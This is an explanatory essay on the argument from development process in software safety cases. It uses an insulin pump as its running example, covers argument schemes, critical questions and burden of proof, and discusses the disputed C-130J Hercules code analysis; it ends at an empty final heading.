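# The Argument from Development Process in Safety Cases

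## Safety cases, argument schemes and critical questions

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A regulator or independent assessor then questions it and decides whether to accept it. Safety cases cover railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms, military aircraft and medical devices, among other systems.

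An assessor who did not watch a team at work has to judge that work partly from records of how the team did it. Safety cases therefore often argue that engineers carried out an activity properly because they used a standard process for it. Yuan and Kelly (2011), computer scientists at the University of York, named this step the argument from development process in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*.

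*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and the theory behind it to the 1990s. Drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument, researchers at York and at the consultancy Adelard pressed developers in the 1990s to write out the reasoning that connects their evidence to their conclusion. Before that, a safety case could be a set of reports from which readers had to work out the reasoning themselves.

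### The parts of a safety case

Yuan and Kelly borrow their running example from Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*: a portable insulin pump for people with diabetes. The device reads a blood-sugar sensor, computes how much insulin the wearer needs and drives a tiny pump that delivers it. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could do harm, turns up eight hazards:

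- insulin overdose
- insulin underdose
- power failure from an exhausted battery
- electrical interference with other medical equipment
- parts of the machine breaking off in the body
- infection
- poor contact of the sensor or actuator
- allergic reaction to the materials or the insulin

The top claim of the safety case is that the pump is acceptably safe to operate. The argument for this claim is that the developers have dealt with each of the eight hazards. Each hazard needs claims of its own. For overdose, one such claim is that the largest single dose the pump computes will never exceed a fixed limit, maxDose.

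The evidence is at the bottom. Yuan and Kelly imagine two items for maxDose, a formal verification (a mathematical proof that the software conforms to its specification) and a set of 400 tests in which no dose went over the limit.

Neither item is conclusive. The proof holds for a mathematical model of the software, which may not match the device. Tests are seldom a random sample of real doses, since testers pick awkward cases on purpose. If these tests were a random sample, 400 clean results would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.75% per dose, which is far too high for a machine that doses someone every day. Neither item shows whether maxDose is medically correct.

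Most developers draw such arguments as diagrams. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the strategies that break claims into smaller ones, and circles for evidence. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* reports that 75% of UK military aircraft have safety arguments in this notation.

### Testing, process and explicit argument

Testing is weaker evidence of safety for software than for a steel beam. As Gurr points out in *Argument Representation for Dependable Computer-Based Systems*, a beam that has carried a given load will carry any smaller one. An ageing beam also tends to show signs of trouble before it breaks. Software that gives a correct result for one input may still fail on a slightly different one, and it seldom gives any warning. Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1972 that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that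 there are none.

Since testers could not vouch for software directly, assessors judged how it had been built. A standard prescribes techniques, the developers follow them and keep records, and the assessor checks the records. The assurance level determines how demanding the required process is. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. DO-178B, a standard for airborne software since replaced by DO-178C, grades software from E to A, with A the strictest. The British defence standard 00-55 also matched techniques to levels.

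Assurance levels are meant to require the most care where failure would do the most damage. For instance, DO-178B requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome on its own, but only at level A. Engineers still disagree about how far a high assurance level leads to safe software.

Explicit safety arguments became the norm largely because of the Piper Alpha accident. On 6 July 1988, escaping gas exploded on the North Sea oil platform, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, as Gurr recounts, found that the owners had complied with the safety regulations. They had even provided the required fireproof emergency room, but it was virtually inaccessible in the emergency. Cullen wanted regulations to set goals rather than list measures. Instead of just showing compliance, the operator would have to argue in a safety case that its own arrangements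 achieved acceptable safety.

A second reason was that prescribed processes suit a stable field with long experience, but work poorly for new technology or a different route to the same goal. Medical regulation made a similar change to the oil industry's. According to *Insulin Pump Software Certification*, the US Food and Drug Administration had relied on process-based guidance, which proved inadequate for many devices that depend on software. For infusion pumps, including insulin pumps, it changed its approval process to include assurance cases (the wider term for safety cases and their equivalents for properties such as security).

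Developers still use test results and process records, but now as evidence in the safety case. They now have to state what each piece of evidence is supposed to establish, and the assessor can disagree. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose 1996 study Gurr summarises, found four kinds of argument in the safety cases of computer systems: from testing, from mathematical proof, from the process that produced the system, and from expert authority.

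### How developers write safety cases now

Writing down a safety argument does not ensure that it is a good one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) finds good practice in industry but many more cases of poor practice. Developers collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached and overlook evidence against it. They often write the safety case after the design is complete, when nothing they discover can change it. Some write one only because a rule requires it.

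His main example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had listed the fuel leak behind the fire as a hazard but, relying on past incident data, rated it improbable.

Hawkins wants developers to attack their own argument at every step, and he uses another infusion pump as an example. Its hazard log contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers ask whether the log is missing any hazards, and a report from earlier pumps shows that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials. They add this hazard and an argument that the search for hazards was rigorous, that experienced people took part and that somebody reviewed the result.

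Hawkins calls this second kind of reasoning a confidence argument and distinguishes it from the risk argument, which deals with the hazards themselves. Process evidence belongs mostly in the confidence argument. In his example, it addresses the general worry that the log may have gaps, but it would not have addressed the report of allergic reactions.

Hawkins has tried the method only on this simplified pump and leaves its validation to later work. The evidence for safety cases in general is also thin. Habli and colleagues found that the main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, and that reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. They do not conclude that safety cases fail, but nobody has properly measured whether the effort would do more good elsewhere.

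### Argument schemes and critical questions

Yuan and Kelly complained in 2011 that a diagram shows a reviewer how an argument is structured but offers little help in finding fault with it. They looked for a remedy in informal logic, the study of arguments as people actually use them. An argument scheme is a recurring pattern of reasoning, stated as premises and a conclusion. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard questions for testing any argument that follows the pattern. A bad answer to one weakens or defeats the argument. According to *Diagramming Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (2002), Arthur Hastings set this modern format in his 1963 doctoral thesis.

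The best-known scheme is the argument from expert opinion. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, gives it three premises, here slightly shortened:

- E is an expert in domain D.
- E asserts that A is true.
- A lies within D.
- Therefore, plausibly, A is true.

Suppose a diabetes specialist states that the chosen maxDose is safe for everyone who will wear the pump. Walton attaches six questions to the scheme, and three of them illustrate how to test her claim. The field question is whether she is an expert in the field the claim belongs to; a specialist in adult diabetes may know little about doses for small children. The trustworthiness question is whether she is personally reliable as a source, so the assessor might ask who is paying her. The backup evidence question is whether her claim rests on evidence, such as a clinical trial, or only on her general impression.

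The inference from her statement to the safety of the dose is presumptive, meaning it holds until someone raises a specific reason for doubt. Deductive logic does not allow this, because a valid deduction with true premises cannot have a false conclusion. Walton illustrates the difference with an argument from a logic textbook: if a man has a good lawyer, he will be acquitted; he has a good lawyer; so he will be acquitted. The conclusion is a reasonable expectation, but it fails if the other side has a better lawyer. If we read the first premise as a rule with exceptions, it supports the conclusion as long as no exception is known. New information can remove that support without showing that anyone reasoned badly.

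In 2005 Walton held that asking any one of the six questions suspends an argument from expert opinion until its proponent answers. In *On a razor's edge* (2014) he distinguished between the questions. If a listener asks what evidence the expert relied on, the proponent has to produce some or give up the argument, but if the listener suggests that the expert is unreliable, the proponent may maintain the argument until the listener offers evidence of it.

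Yuan and Kelly do not sort their questions in this way. Safety review seems closer to the stricter rule, at least as Gurr describes it, since assessors may question any evidence or assumption and developers must then strengthen the case.

Doubts also differ in whether they attack the conclusion or the support for it. The philosopher John Pollock's example is an object that looks red. A visitor sees a vase that looks red and concludes that it is red, but then notices a red lamp shining on it. A white vase would look the same under that lamp, so the vase's appearance no longer supports her conclusion, though the vase may well be red. This is an undercutting doubt, a reason to think that the premise does not support the conclusion. If she carries the vase into daylight and sees that it is white, she has a rebuttal, a reason to think the conclusion is false.

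For the insulin pump, a single test in which the dose exceeded maxDose would rebut the claim that no dose ever does. If the testers had loaded an old version of the software, that would undercut the 400 clean results and leave the claim about the current version open. Most doubts about process undercut the evidence without rebutting the claim, since even an inexperienced tester in a hurry may have tested the pump correctly.

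### The ten schemes of 2011

Yuan and Kelly propose ten schemes for safety arguments. Hazard avoidance and functional decomposition usually appear near the top of a safety case. Hazard avoidance is the hazard-by-hazard argument for the pump, and functional decomposition is the argument that each safety-related function is safe and that the functions do not interact dangerously. Two more schemes concern how likely a failure is, one using fault trees (diagrams that trace a hazard back to its root causes) and the other using historical data. Formal verification, verification testing and validation testing (trying the product under the conditions of real use) each have a scheme. The eighth scheme combines diverse forms of evidence for one claim, the ninth relies on redundant components, and the tenth is the argument from development process.

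Some of the critical questions are linked to real accidents. For arguments from hazard avoidance, one such question is how complete the list of hazards is. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Crosswinds tilted the aircraft, and one wheel touched down before the other. Because braking in the air is dangerous, the braking system was designed to stay off until both wheels were on the ground. The brakes therefore did not work for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly attribute the accident to an undiscovered hazard.

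The ten schemes come from the safety engineering literature, including several from Kelly's 1999 doctoral thesis and the one on historical data from the Nimrod review. Yuan and Kelly describe them as commonly used but don't count how often each occurs in real safety cases, and they say that the list could be longer. The ten are therefore better read as two specialists' account of how people in their field reason than as a survey of the field. Walton's schemes have somewhat better empirical support, since he derived them from collections of real arguments.

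The other schemes for formal verification and the two kinds of testing each include a critical question about whether the work was done properly. Yuan and Kelly suggest answering it by pointing to the experience of the people who did the work and, for verification testing, to their use of best-practice tools and methods. The argument from development process also answers this question, because it concludes that the team carried out the activity properly.

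## What the argument claims and what it leaves unsaid

Yuan and Kelly give the argument from development process a single premise. Apart from small corrections of grammar, the wording is theirs:

- Premise: a standard process is used to carry out activity A.
- Conclusion: so activity A is properly carried out.

They attach three critical questions:

- Applicability question: is the process applicable to this situation?
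- Experience question: are the developers who carried out the activity sufficiently experienced?
- Constraint question: is there any time or cost constraint when carrying out this activity?

The questions come from a contrast with manufacturing. Yuan and Kelly write that in a factory, a strict process leads to a good product. Engineers design software rather than manufacture it, so its quality also depends on their skill and experience, on how novel the application is, and on time and money. The experience and constraint questions cover two of these factors directly. Novelty has no question of its own, but it fits best under applicability, since the process may not have been meant for a new kind of product.

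Their own example cites a published standard for testing medical packages in support of all the insulin pump's tests. A smaller activity makes it easier to see how the argument works. Suppose the pump's manufacturer has a written inspection procedure for code reviews. Four engineers each read the code alone, with a checklist of common mistakes such as mixed-up units and missing limits. They then meet, and a moderator who did not write the code logs every defect they found. The programmer corrects the defects, and the moderator checks each correction before closing the review. A team applies this procedure to the dosing routine, the part of the software that computes each dose. The safety case can now argue:

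- Premise: the team used the company's inspection procedure to review the dosing routine.
- Conclusion: the team properly reviewed the dosing routine.

An assessor would ask whether the procedure suits this kind of code, whether the four engineers had reviewed anything like it before, and whether an approaching launch date had cut the review short.

### A good review of a faulty routine

The conclusion is about the review, so it can be true even if the pump is dangerous. Suppose the dosing routine subtracts from each dose the insulin still active in the wearer's body. It estimates this amount from the time since the last dose, as measured by the pump's clock. A wearer flies from New York to London and moves the clock forward five hours. The last dose now looks five hours older than it is, so the routine treats that insulin as used up and delivers a full dose while the earlier one is still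 active. Each dose is below maxDose, but together they are an overdose.

The four engineers read every line of this routine. They checked the subtraction, the units and the limit, and found seven other defects, which the programmer corrected. The code matched its specification, the checklist had no entry for clock changes, and none of the engineers thought of a clock change. They did the review properly by any reasonable standard. Conversely, a careless team may approve a routine that happens to have no faults.

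Yuan and Kelly acknowledge that a development process gives no direct evidence of product quality. They offer the argument from development process as support for another argument that has direct evidence, such as one from testing.

The word "properly" is also ambiguous. If it only means "as the procedure prescribes", the conclusion adds little to the premise, and there is no reason to ask about experience, because novices can complete every item on a checklist. The three questions make sense only if "properly" means something like "as competent engineers would do it". The argument then has real content, but it can fail even when every record is in order.

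### Did the team follow the process?

A safety case can state that the manufacturer "uses" an inspection procedure when very different things have happened. Each of them calls for different records:

| What happened | Records that would support it, for the code review |
|---|---|
| The safety case cites the process | The procedure itself, with its version number |
| The developers planned to follow it | A plan that names the procedure, the reviewers, the moderator and the dates |
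| They followed part of it | Records of the completed steps, and reasons for omitting the others |
| They followed all of it | Reading times, the defect log and the moderator's checks, for the whole routine and for the version in the finished pump |

Only the last row fully supports the premise. Developers often start the argument before the work, which makes it easy to confuse planning an activity with doing it. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, explains that at the planning stage a process-based argument shows that the developers have planned each activity, and that the work itself begins once the plans are approved. Under the airborne software standard DO-178C, developers typically first contact the certification body after initial planning, to get the plan approved. A planning argument is appropriate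 at that point, but it becomes misleading if the same text is still in the safety case when the pump goes on sale.

Ul Muram and her co-authors built a tool that looks for one flaw in such arguments, the omission of evidence crucial to a claim. Engineers first model the process in software as phases, activities and tasks, with the roles responsible for each task and the evidence attached to each role. They enter the standard's requirements separately. The tool then matches each requirement against the evidence for the process element with the same name. Where it finds neither evidence nor a reason for leaving it out, it reports the gap and recommends what to add. The engineers correct the model and rerun the check until no gaps remain, and the tool then generates a safety argument from the model.

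They tried it on the development plan for software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The space standard they used, ECSS-E-ST-40C, does not specify the competencies each role needs, so they adapted those for the software architect from a railway standard and took the rest from industrial requirements. Three roles had sufficient evidence. The model contained no record of the control engineer having a university degree or experience with three named software tools, and no evidence of the development team leader's skills. After the engineers filled these gaps, a second run found no others.

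These are useful to find, and a human reviewer can easily miss them in a large safety case. Ul Muram and colleagues also describe the resulting arguments as free from fallacies, although the tool checks for only one kind. They state that the tool saves time and cost, but report no measurements and no comparison with human reviewers.

More importantly for the premise, the tool checks the model of the process rather than the work itself. In the code review, it would flag the moderator's missing training record but would not detect that she was on leave that week and nobody took her place. To establish that, an assessor needs records made during the review or interviews with the people who took part.

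### The unstated link

Even with perfect records of the review, the argument depends on an unstated generalisation that people who follow this process usually do the work well, because the stated premise establishes only that they followed it.

Toulmin called such a link a warrant. His standard example is that Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British subject; the warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are. Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, treat the warrant as a hidden premise that the parties can bring into the open. The argument for the code review then has two premises:

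- The team followed the inspection procedure when it reviewed the dosing routine.
- People who follow this procedure usually review code well.
- So, presumably, the team reviewed the dosing routine well.

Once the link is written down, an assessor can ask what supports it. The manufacturer might reply with figures from earlier pumps, comparing the faults that reviews under this procedure caught with those that turned up later. Without such figures, the link rests on general opinion about code reviews, and the evidence about standard processes is mixed.

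The word "usually" allows for exceptions, just as the argument about Harry allows that he may have become an American citizen. All three critical questions are about exceptions of this kind. Perhaps the procedure was written for office software and doesn't cover timing, or the reviewers had never seen code for a medical device. They may have had one afternoon for work that normally takes a week. In each case the team may have followed every step, but the usual connection between following the procedure and doing good work no longer holds.

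The doubts are therefore undercutting ones, and the review may still have been good. A rebuttal would need evidence about the review itself. If a second team read the same code and found twenty mistakes of the kinds on the checklist, that would be strong evidence that the first team had reviewed it badly. The clock fault alone would not be strong evidence, because competent reviewers could have missed it.

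The bad answer is "no" for the applicability and experience questions but "yes" for the constraint question. On a form, three ticks under "yes" would therefore look reassuring even though one of them meant that the team was short of time or money. Rewording the constraint question as "Did the team have enough time and money?" would make "yes" the good answer to all three. It would also be fairer, since almost every project has some deadline.

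### Four questions that are not on the list

An assessor could get good answers to all three questions and still have reason to doubt the code review.

The most obvious omission is whether the team followed the process. A good reason for leaving it out comes from Verheij, who has worked on computer models of legal argument. He holds that critical questions about a scheme's premises are redundant, because anyone can ask whether a premise is true. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, answer that this works for a fixed set of facts but not for a dialogue, where it matters what happens if nobody asks. In their example from Dutch civil law, a plaintiff who claims to have a contract with the defendant must produce evidence of an offer and an acceptance, even if the defendant says nothing. Once he has produced it, the defendant's continued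 silence counts as consent. A safety case needs a similar rule, because otherwise a bare reference to the inspection procedure stands whenever an assessor fails to query it.

The scheme also has no question about whether the process is any good. The applicability question comes close, but a process can fit a situation and still be poor. A procedure that let reviewers skim the code during the meeting, without reading it beforehand, would apply to the dosing routine as well as it does to any other code, but it would probably find few faults in any of it. This doubt is more fundamental than an exception because it concerns the general link between process and good work.

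The argument also omits the tools used in review. Reviewers often read code through software that shows only the lines changed since the last version. If someone has set it up to compare the wrong versions, some changes will not appear. Even experienced reviewers who have plenty of time and follow a suitable procedure exactly will then approve code they have never seen.

The last omission is the reviewers' independence. An engineer who reviews her own code tends to repeat the assumptions she made when writing it, and one who reviews his manager's code may be reluctant to find faults. Independence can also conflict with experience, since the person who knows most about the dosing routine is probably the one who wrote it. An assessor who asks only about experience would approve of having that person on the review team.

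Other writers on safety cases do cover these points. Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz (2019), in *Representing Process Characteristics to Increase Confidence in Assurance Case Arguments*, combined earlier checklists with a study of published assurance cases for medical devices, air traffic and railways. They arrived at eight things that developers should document about any item of evidence, here applied to the report of the code review:

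- Artefact: what the report is, which version it is and where to find it.
- Author: who did the review, with their knowledge of the field, technical competence, independence and organisation as a team.
- Process: the procedure, method or technique they used.
- Tool: the software they relied on.
- Contents: the quality of the report and its role in the safety case.
- Language: its abbreviations, symbols and conventions.
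- Associations: the other documents it depends on, such as the specification of the dosing routine, and how good those are.
- Reviews: who checked the report, and what the authors did about their remarks.

The author and tool entries directly cover independence and tools. The version number matters because even a flawless review of last month's dosing routine is weak evidence about this month's.

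Documenting all of this for every item in a safety case would take a lot of work and give the reader too much to read. Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz therefore separate generic characteristics, such as a reviewer's name, from those that matter only in a particular context. For a hazard analysis, the safety case should mention an engineer's training in hazard analysis and leave out her certificate in project management. They keep the context-specific details as separate backing evidence and use them only to answer a specific doubt. This seems sensible, though so far they have tried it only by rewriting one existing assurance case, and they acknowledge that it needs sounder validation.

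### Who has to answer

Suppose the assessor asks whether the four reviewers were experienced, and the manufacturer replies that the assessor must show they were not. This reply has some basis in theory. Godden and Walton (2007) describe the standard account, in which successfully using a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to the objector. But accounts differ on whether the objector can shift the burden back just by asking a critical question.

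Gordon and colleagues sort what an argument relies on into three types. The arguer must support an ordinary premise from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then the arguer must support it. An exception counts against the argument only when the challenger has produced evidence for it. In their earlier paper, Gordon and Walton called assumptions "presumptions". They changed the name because it clashed with legal usage, where a prosecutor cannot overturn the presumption of innocence just by questioning it.

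For the argument from expert opinion, this makes the expert's evidence an assumption and her unreliability an exception, as Walton did in 2014. Gordon and colleagues' reason is that it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove there has never been any. More generally, they want the party with better access to the evidence to produce it. They regard this as a policy choice that each field has to make for itself.

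The principle of access gives fairly clear results for the argument from development process. The claim that the team followed the procedure is an ordinary premise, so the manufacturer should supply the records without being asked. The three critical questions look like assumptions, because the manufacturer chose the procedure, employs the reviewers and keeps the timesheets, while an assessor may be unable to find out how long the review took. The same applies to tools and independence.

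The constraint question is the least clear case. Showing that nobody was under any pressure means proving a negative, which was the reason for making unreliability an exception. However, the manufacturer can more easily produce the planned and actual hours. If the assessor first had to find evidence of haste, the question would rarely be answered.

Producing some evidence is also different from producing enough. In the Californian murder trial that Gordon and colleagues use as an example, the defendant has to produce some evidence of self-defence. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that he did not act in self-defence. Lawyers call the first duty the burden of production and the second the burden of persuasion.

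How much is enough depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the manufacturer produces training certificates for all four reviewers, and the assessor finds that two of them joined the company only a month before the review. The model has three standards:

- Scintilla of evidence: one argument in favour whose premises hold is sufficient. The certificates settle the matter.
- Best argument: some argument in favour must have priority over every argument against that still stands. Someone has to decide whether the certificates outweigh the short service.
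- Dialectical validity: no argument against may be left standing. The manufacturer has to defeat the objection, for instance by showing that both reviewers had spent years on pump software elsewhere.

The scintilla standard is plainly too weak for a machine that can kill its wearer. Choosing between the other two is harder, and the model does not include a rule for it. Walton and Gordon compared two such models for legal argument and concluded that the applicable standard is a legal issue open to argument. A regulator could avoid that dispute by setting the standard in advance, perhaps with a stricter one for higher assurance levels.

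### Software for review dialogues

Rules about who must answer a question are of little use if the question gets lost in emails and comments. *Argument-based approach to computer system safety engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2012) combines ten schemes with a model of the dialogue between developer and reviewer. The York group also built software for such dialogues, DiaSAR, which is described in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*.

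The developer first draws the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, then passes the turn to the reviewer. The reviewer can criticize any claim in the diagram by asking a yes-or-no question, challenging the developer to give a reason for the claim, asking for clarification, presenting a counter-argument, leaving a comment, or requiring the developer to resolve a conflict between two claims. Each criticism appears as a symbol on the diagram. One sample question is whether the analyst is experienced, which is close to the experience question.

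The developer then has to respond to every criticism before handing back the turn. The developer answers a yes-or-no question by making a claim or withdrawing the one in doubt. Every line of argument in the diagram must end in at least one item of evidence, so a new claim that the reviewers of the dosing routine were experienced needs something like a training record beneath it. The exchange continues until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the developer withdraws it, and the software keeps the full history.

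In effect, DiaSAR treats every critical question as an assumption, so the reviewer only has to ask one to oblige the developer to answer. That suits the argument from development process, where the developer holds most of the evidence. But the software only enforces the form of the answer, so it would accept a training record for the wrong programming language unless the reviewer noticed and objected.

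The group tested three successive versions. Two safety engineers tried the latest one separately for about an hour each, acting as both developer and reviewer, and completed their tasks without difficulty. Two specialists in human-computer interaction then tried to learn the system without help. In a questionnaire, they scored it between 4 and 5 on every criterion, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaging 4.3.

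Participants also pointed out that if the developer withdraws a claim, other claims may lose their only support, and nothing on the screen shows it. This would matter for process evidence, because a manufacturer that withdrew its claim about the code review might not notice which other parts of the safety case had relied on it.

Four people are too few to establish much, and the trials measured only whether the system was easy to use. Nobody compared reviews done with and without it to see which found more flaws in a safety argument. The group notes that the quality of a review still depends largely on the participants' skill. When the paper was published, the group planned to add the schemes and their critical questions to the software but had not yet done so, so a reviewer who did not think to ask about experience, deadlines or independence would get no reminder.

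## Whether a standard process yields safe software

The argument from development process concludes only that a team carried out one activity properly. Many safety standards depend on a much stronger claim. They prescribe a set of techniques for each assurance level, and the developer and the assessor both accept that a system built with those techniques is as safe as the level demands. In the same form as the scheme, the reasoning is:

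- Premise: the developers followed the process that the standard prescribes for this assurance level.
- Conclusion: so the system is as safe as this assurance level requires.

Yuan and Kelly describe the claim that a standard process yields safe software as the fundamental assumption of the process-based approach, and they reject it. Developers can follow every prescribed step and still leave a fault that contributes to a hazard, as when the reviewers of the insulin pump's dosing routine missed the clock-change fault. Yuan and Kelly also hold that nobody can demonstrate a direct causal link between the prescribed processes and high levels of safety. As evidence that the assumption sometimes fails, they cite a 1999 conference paper by K. J. Harrison on the software of the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft.

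Prescribed processes may well make software safer on average, even if nobody can demonstrate a causal link. The results are hard to observe. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments* that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents and that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive. The required levels of safety are also extremely high. If a level allows one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would take a century, on average, to have one.

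### Why the factory argument does not transfer

Yuan and Kelly's reason is that software differs from manufacturing. In a factory that makes insulin pumps, the process keeps thousands of copies close to one design. Inspectors measure pumps during production, and if the seals are getting thinner, they adjust the machine. A process that produced good pumps last month will probably produce good pumps this month, because the product is the same.

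Software involves almost no manufacturing in this sense, since copying a program is easy and nearly perfect. If the dosing routine has a fault, every pump has it. All the difficult work is design, and each design is partly new, so a team's success with its last product is weaker evidence about the next one.

This explains why the factory argument does not transfer to software, but process could still affect design. Standards with assurance levels imply that software developed to a higher level should be less prone to critical failures, a prediction that Weaver and colleagues state explicitly. Counting the faults in code built to different levels would test this prediction at least roughly, and the analysis of the Hercules software seemed to have done so.

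### The analysis of the Hercules software

Lockheed had been building the Hercules since 1955 when it redesigned the aircraft as the C-130J, with new propulsion, new electronics and a lot of new software. The British Ministry of Defence decided to buy it. As Granville and Harrison (1998) report in *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification of Airborne Software*, the aircraft contained many safety-critical software systems, so third parties were to carry out a detailed assessment.

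Lloyd's Register led the assessment, working with Aerosystems International. The two companies used static analysis, which examines code without running it. One technique traces the paths through a program to find any where it reads a variable before giving it a value. Tests may never follow such a path if it is rare. Other techniques work out which inputs affect which outputs, or attempt formal verification.

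*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) gives error rates from the analysis of military aircraft software. German, who worked for the British defence research company QinetiQ, does not name the aircraft. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, identifies the project as the C-130J. The systems analysed ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and included flight control, engine control, fuel management and anti-skid brakes.

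German counted "anomalies" per thousand lines of code, and the table gives his figures for three of the languages. SPARK is a restricted version of the language Ada, with added notes that a tool can check against what the code does.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated) |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated) |
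| SPARK | no separate figure | 4 | no separate figure |

According to German, about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. An Ada program of 100,000 lines with the average rate would have 2,500 anomalies, about 25 of them relevant to safety. Slides by Adelard quote a 2006 estimate by McDermid and Kelly that one fault per thousand lines is world class for safety-critical software. Even the SPARK figure looks worse than that, although an anomaly is not necessarily a fault.

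The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between DO-178B level A and level B software, although only level A requires tests of each condition in a decision. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. He also reported surprising amounts of dead code (code that can never run) at both levels.

*SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, the company behind the SPARK tools, makes the stronger claim that Aerosystems found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified to level A. If that is right, the aircraft's software is a clear counterexample to the assumption that following the process for a level achieves the safety of that level.

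### Daniels's objections

Daniels thinks that German's article supports no conclusion about DO-178B. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, says that most of the software had not yet gone through DO-178B verification when the analysts received it. Chapman (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, quotes a message in which Daniels blames "timescale pressures" for the decision to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. If he is right, the rates describe unfinished software, and the developers could still have found the faults themselves.

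He also objects that the published rates include every category of anomaly the analysts used. There were about seven, ranging from a defect that could cause a catastrophic failure to a spelling mistake in a document.

Daniels himself analysed the worst program, which was written in C and had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match its design. He later heard that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the code. The engineer responsible for checking compliance rejected the software, and another supplier provided a replacement. The highest figure in German's table therefore belongs to a program that failed certification, which is, if anything, an example of DO-178B working as intended.

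Chapman had worked with a Praxis team on the aircraft's mission computer. He asked Daniels whether all the code was untested or only the part Daniels had seen, and whether German had used those same systems to compare the two levels. Daniels replied that he had also known about Aerosystems' work, which covered about half the software. He wrote that some programs might have completed DO-178B verification but most had not. He did not say which programs were in the comparison.

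### Two accounts of the same analysis

Praxis and Daniels disagree about more than the timing:

| | Praxis Critical Systems | Daniels |
|---|---|---|
| When the analysis took place | After the aircraft's certification | In 1995 or about 1996, mostly before DO-178B verification |
| Who did it | Aerosystems | Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, about half each |
| Which software it covered | All the aircraft's software systems | Only level A and level B software |
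| What the analysts counted | Residual errors, some of them safety-critical | Everything from catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes |
| What follows about levels A and B | No statistically significant difference | Nothing about DO-178B |

Praxis had a commercial interest in its version, because errors that survive level A certification give customers a good reason to buy tools that find errors. Its ratios are also larger than German's. Praxis reports that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of Ada code, which had a tenth of the errors of C code. In German's averages, SPARK has about a sixth of the anomalies of Ada, and Ada has between a seventh as many as C and roughly the same number. Praxis and German may have counted different things.

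Daniels had less reason to favour his own version, since he had helped to develop the main SPARK tool before joining Lloyd's Register and later worked for Praxis. But he was recalling work from some twenty years earlier, and his account has become firmer over time. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels (2014) wrote that the analysis had come before the end of testing "in many cases", but by 2019 he said that it had done so in the majority. A paper he published earlier in 2014 quoted German's comparison of the two levels without objecting to it. He says that he contested the article on an older mailing list, and that he tried to contact German but got no response.

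Granville and Harrison's 1998 paper gives some independent support to Daniels. They wrote that the Ministry would "shortly take delivery" of the aircraft, and they could already describe the experience and benefits of the assessment, so at least part of the analysis came before delivery. However, this does not show whether Lockheed's suppliers had finished verifying their software. Aerosystems may also have done further work after certification, in which case both accounts could be partly right.

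### What the Hercules figures can support

If Daniels is right about the timing, we would expect code at levels A and B to look alike. The levels share most of their requirements, and the difference German had in mind is in testing, which cannot make level A code cleaner before anyone has done it.

The finding of "no significant difference" between the two levels is weak evidence even if every program had its certificate. German gives neither the anomaly rates for the two levels nor the number of programs at each. Anomaly rates ranged from 4 to 500 per thousand lines, so with only a few programs per level, variation between suppliers and languages could hide even a large difference between levels.

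The comparison also leaves out the most important case, software developed without a strict process. Both groups of programs were supposed to follow one. At most, the result would show that the additional work for level A brings little improvement over level B, not that software developed to DO-178B is no safer than other software.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, software can go through the strictest process and still contain faults. Daniels himself writes that level A software is far from defect-free. This refutes the claim that following the process guarantees safety, but not the claim that the process helps.

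Daniels also accepts the differences between languages. The one SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program, and automatically generated code had fewer than handwritten code. Language and code generation are part of the development process, so the figures are some evidence that process matters. They suggest that the choice of language and tools may matter more than the step from level B to level A.

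Even so, they are not a fair test of SPARK. The only SPARK program was the mission computer software, which Lockheed developed with help from Praxis, the SPARK specialists. The engineers specified the requirements in precise mathematical tables before writing any code. In a paper attached to the brochure, Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed describe the software's many functions as independent of each other and simple to define. Careful specification, expert help and an easier problem could each explain part of the low rate. Suppliers also varied so much that the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program.

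### The safety record of certified aircraft

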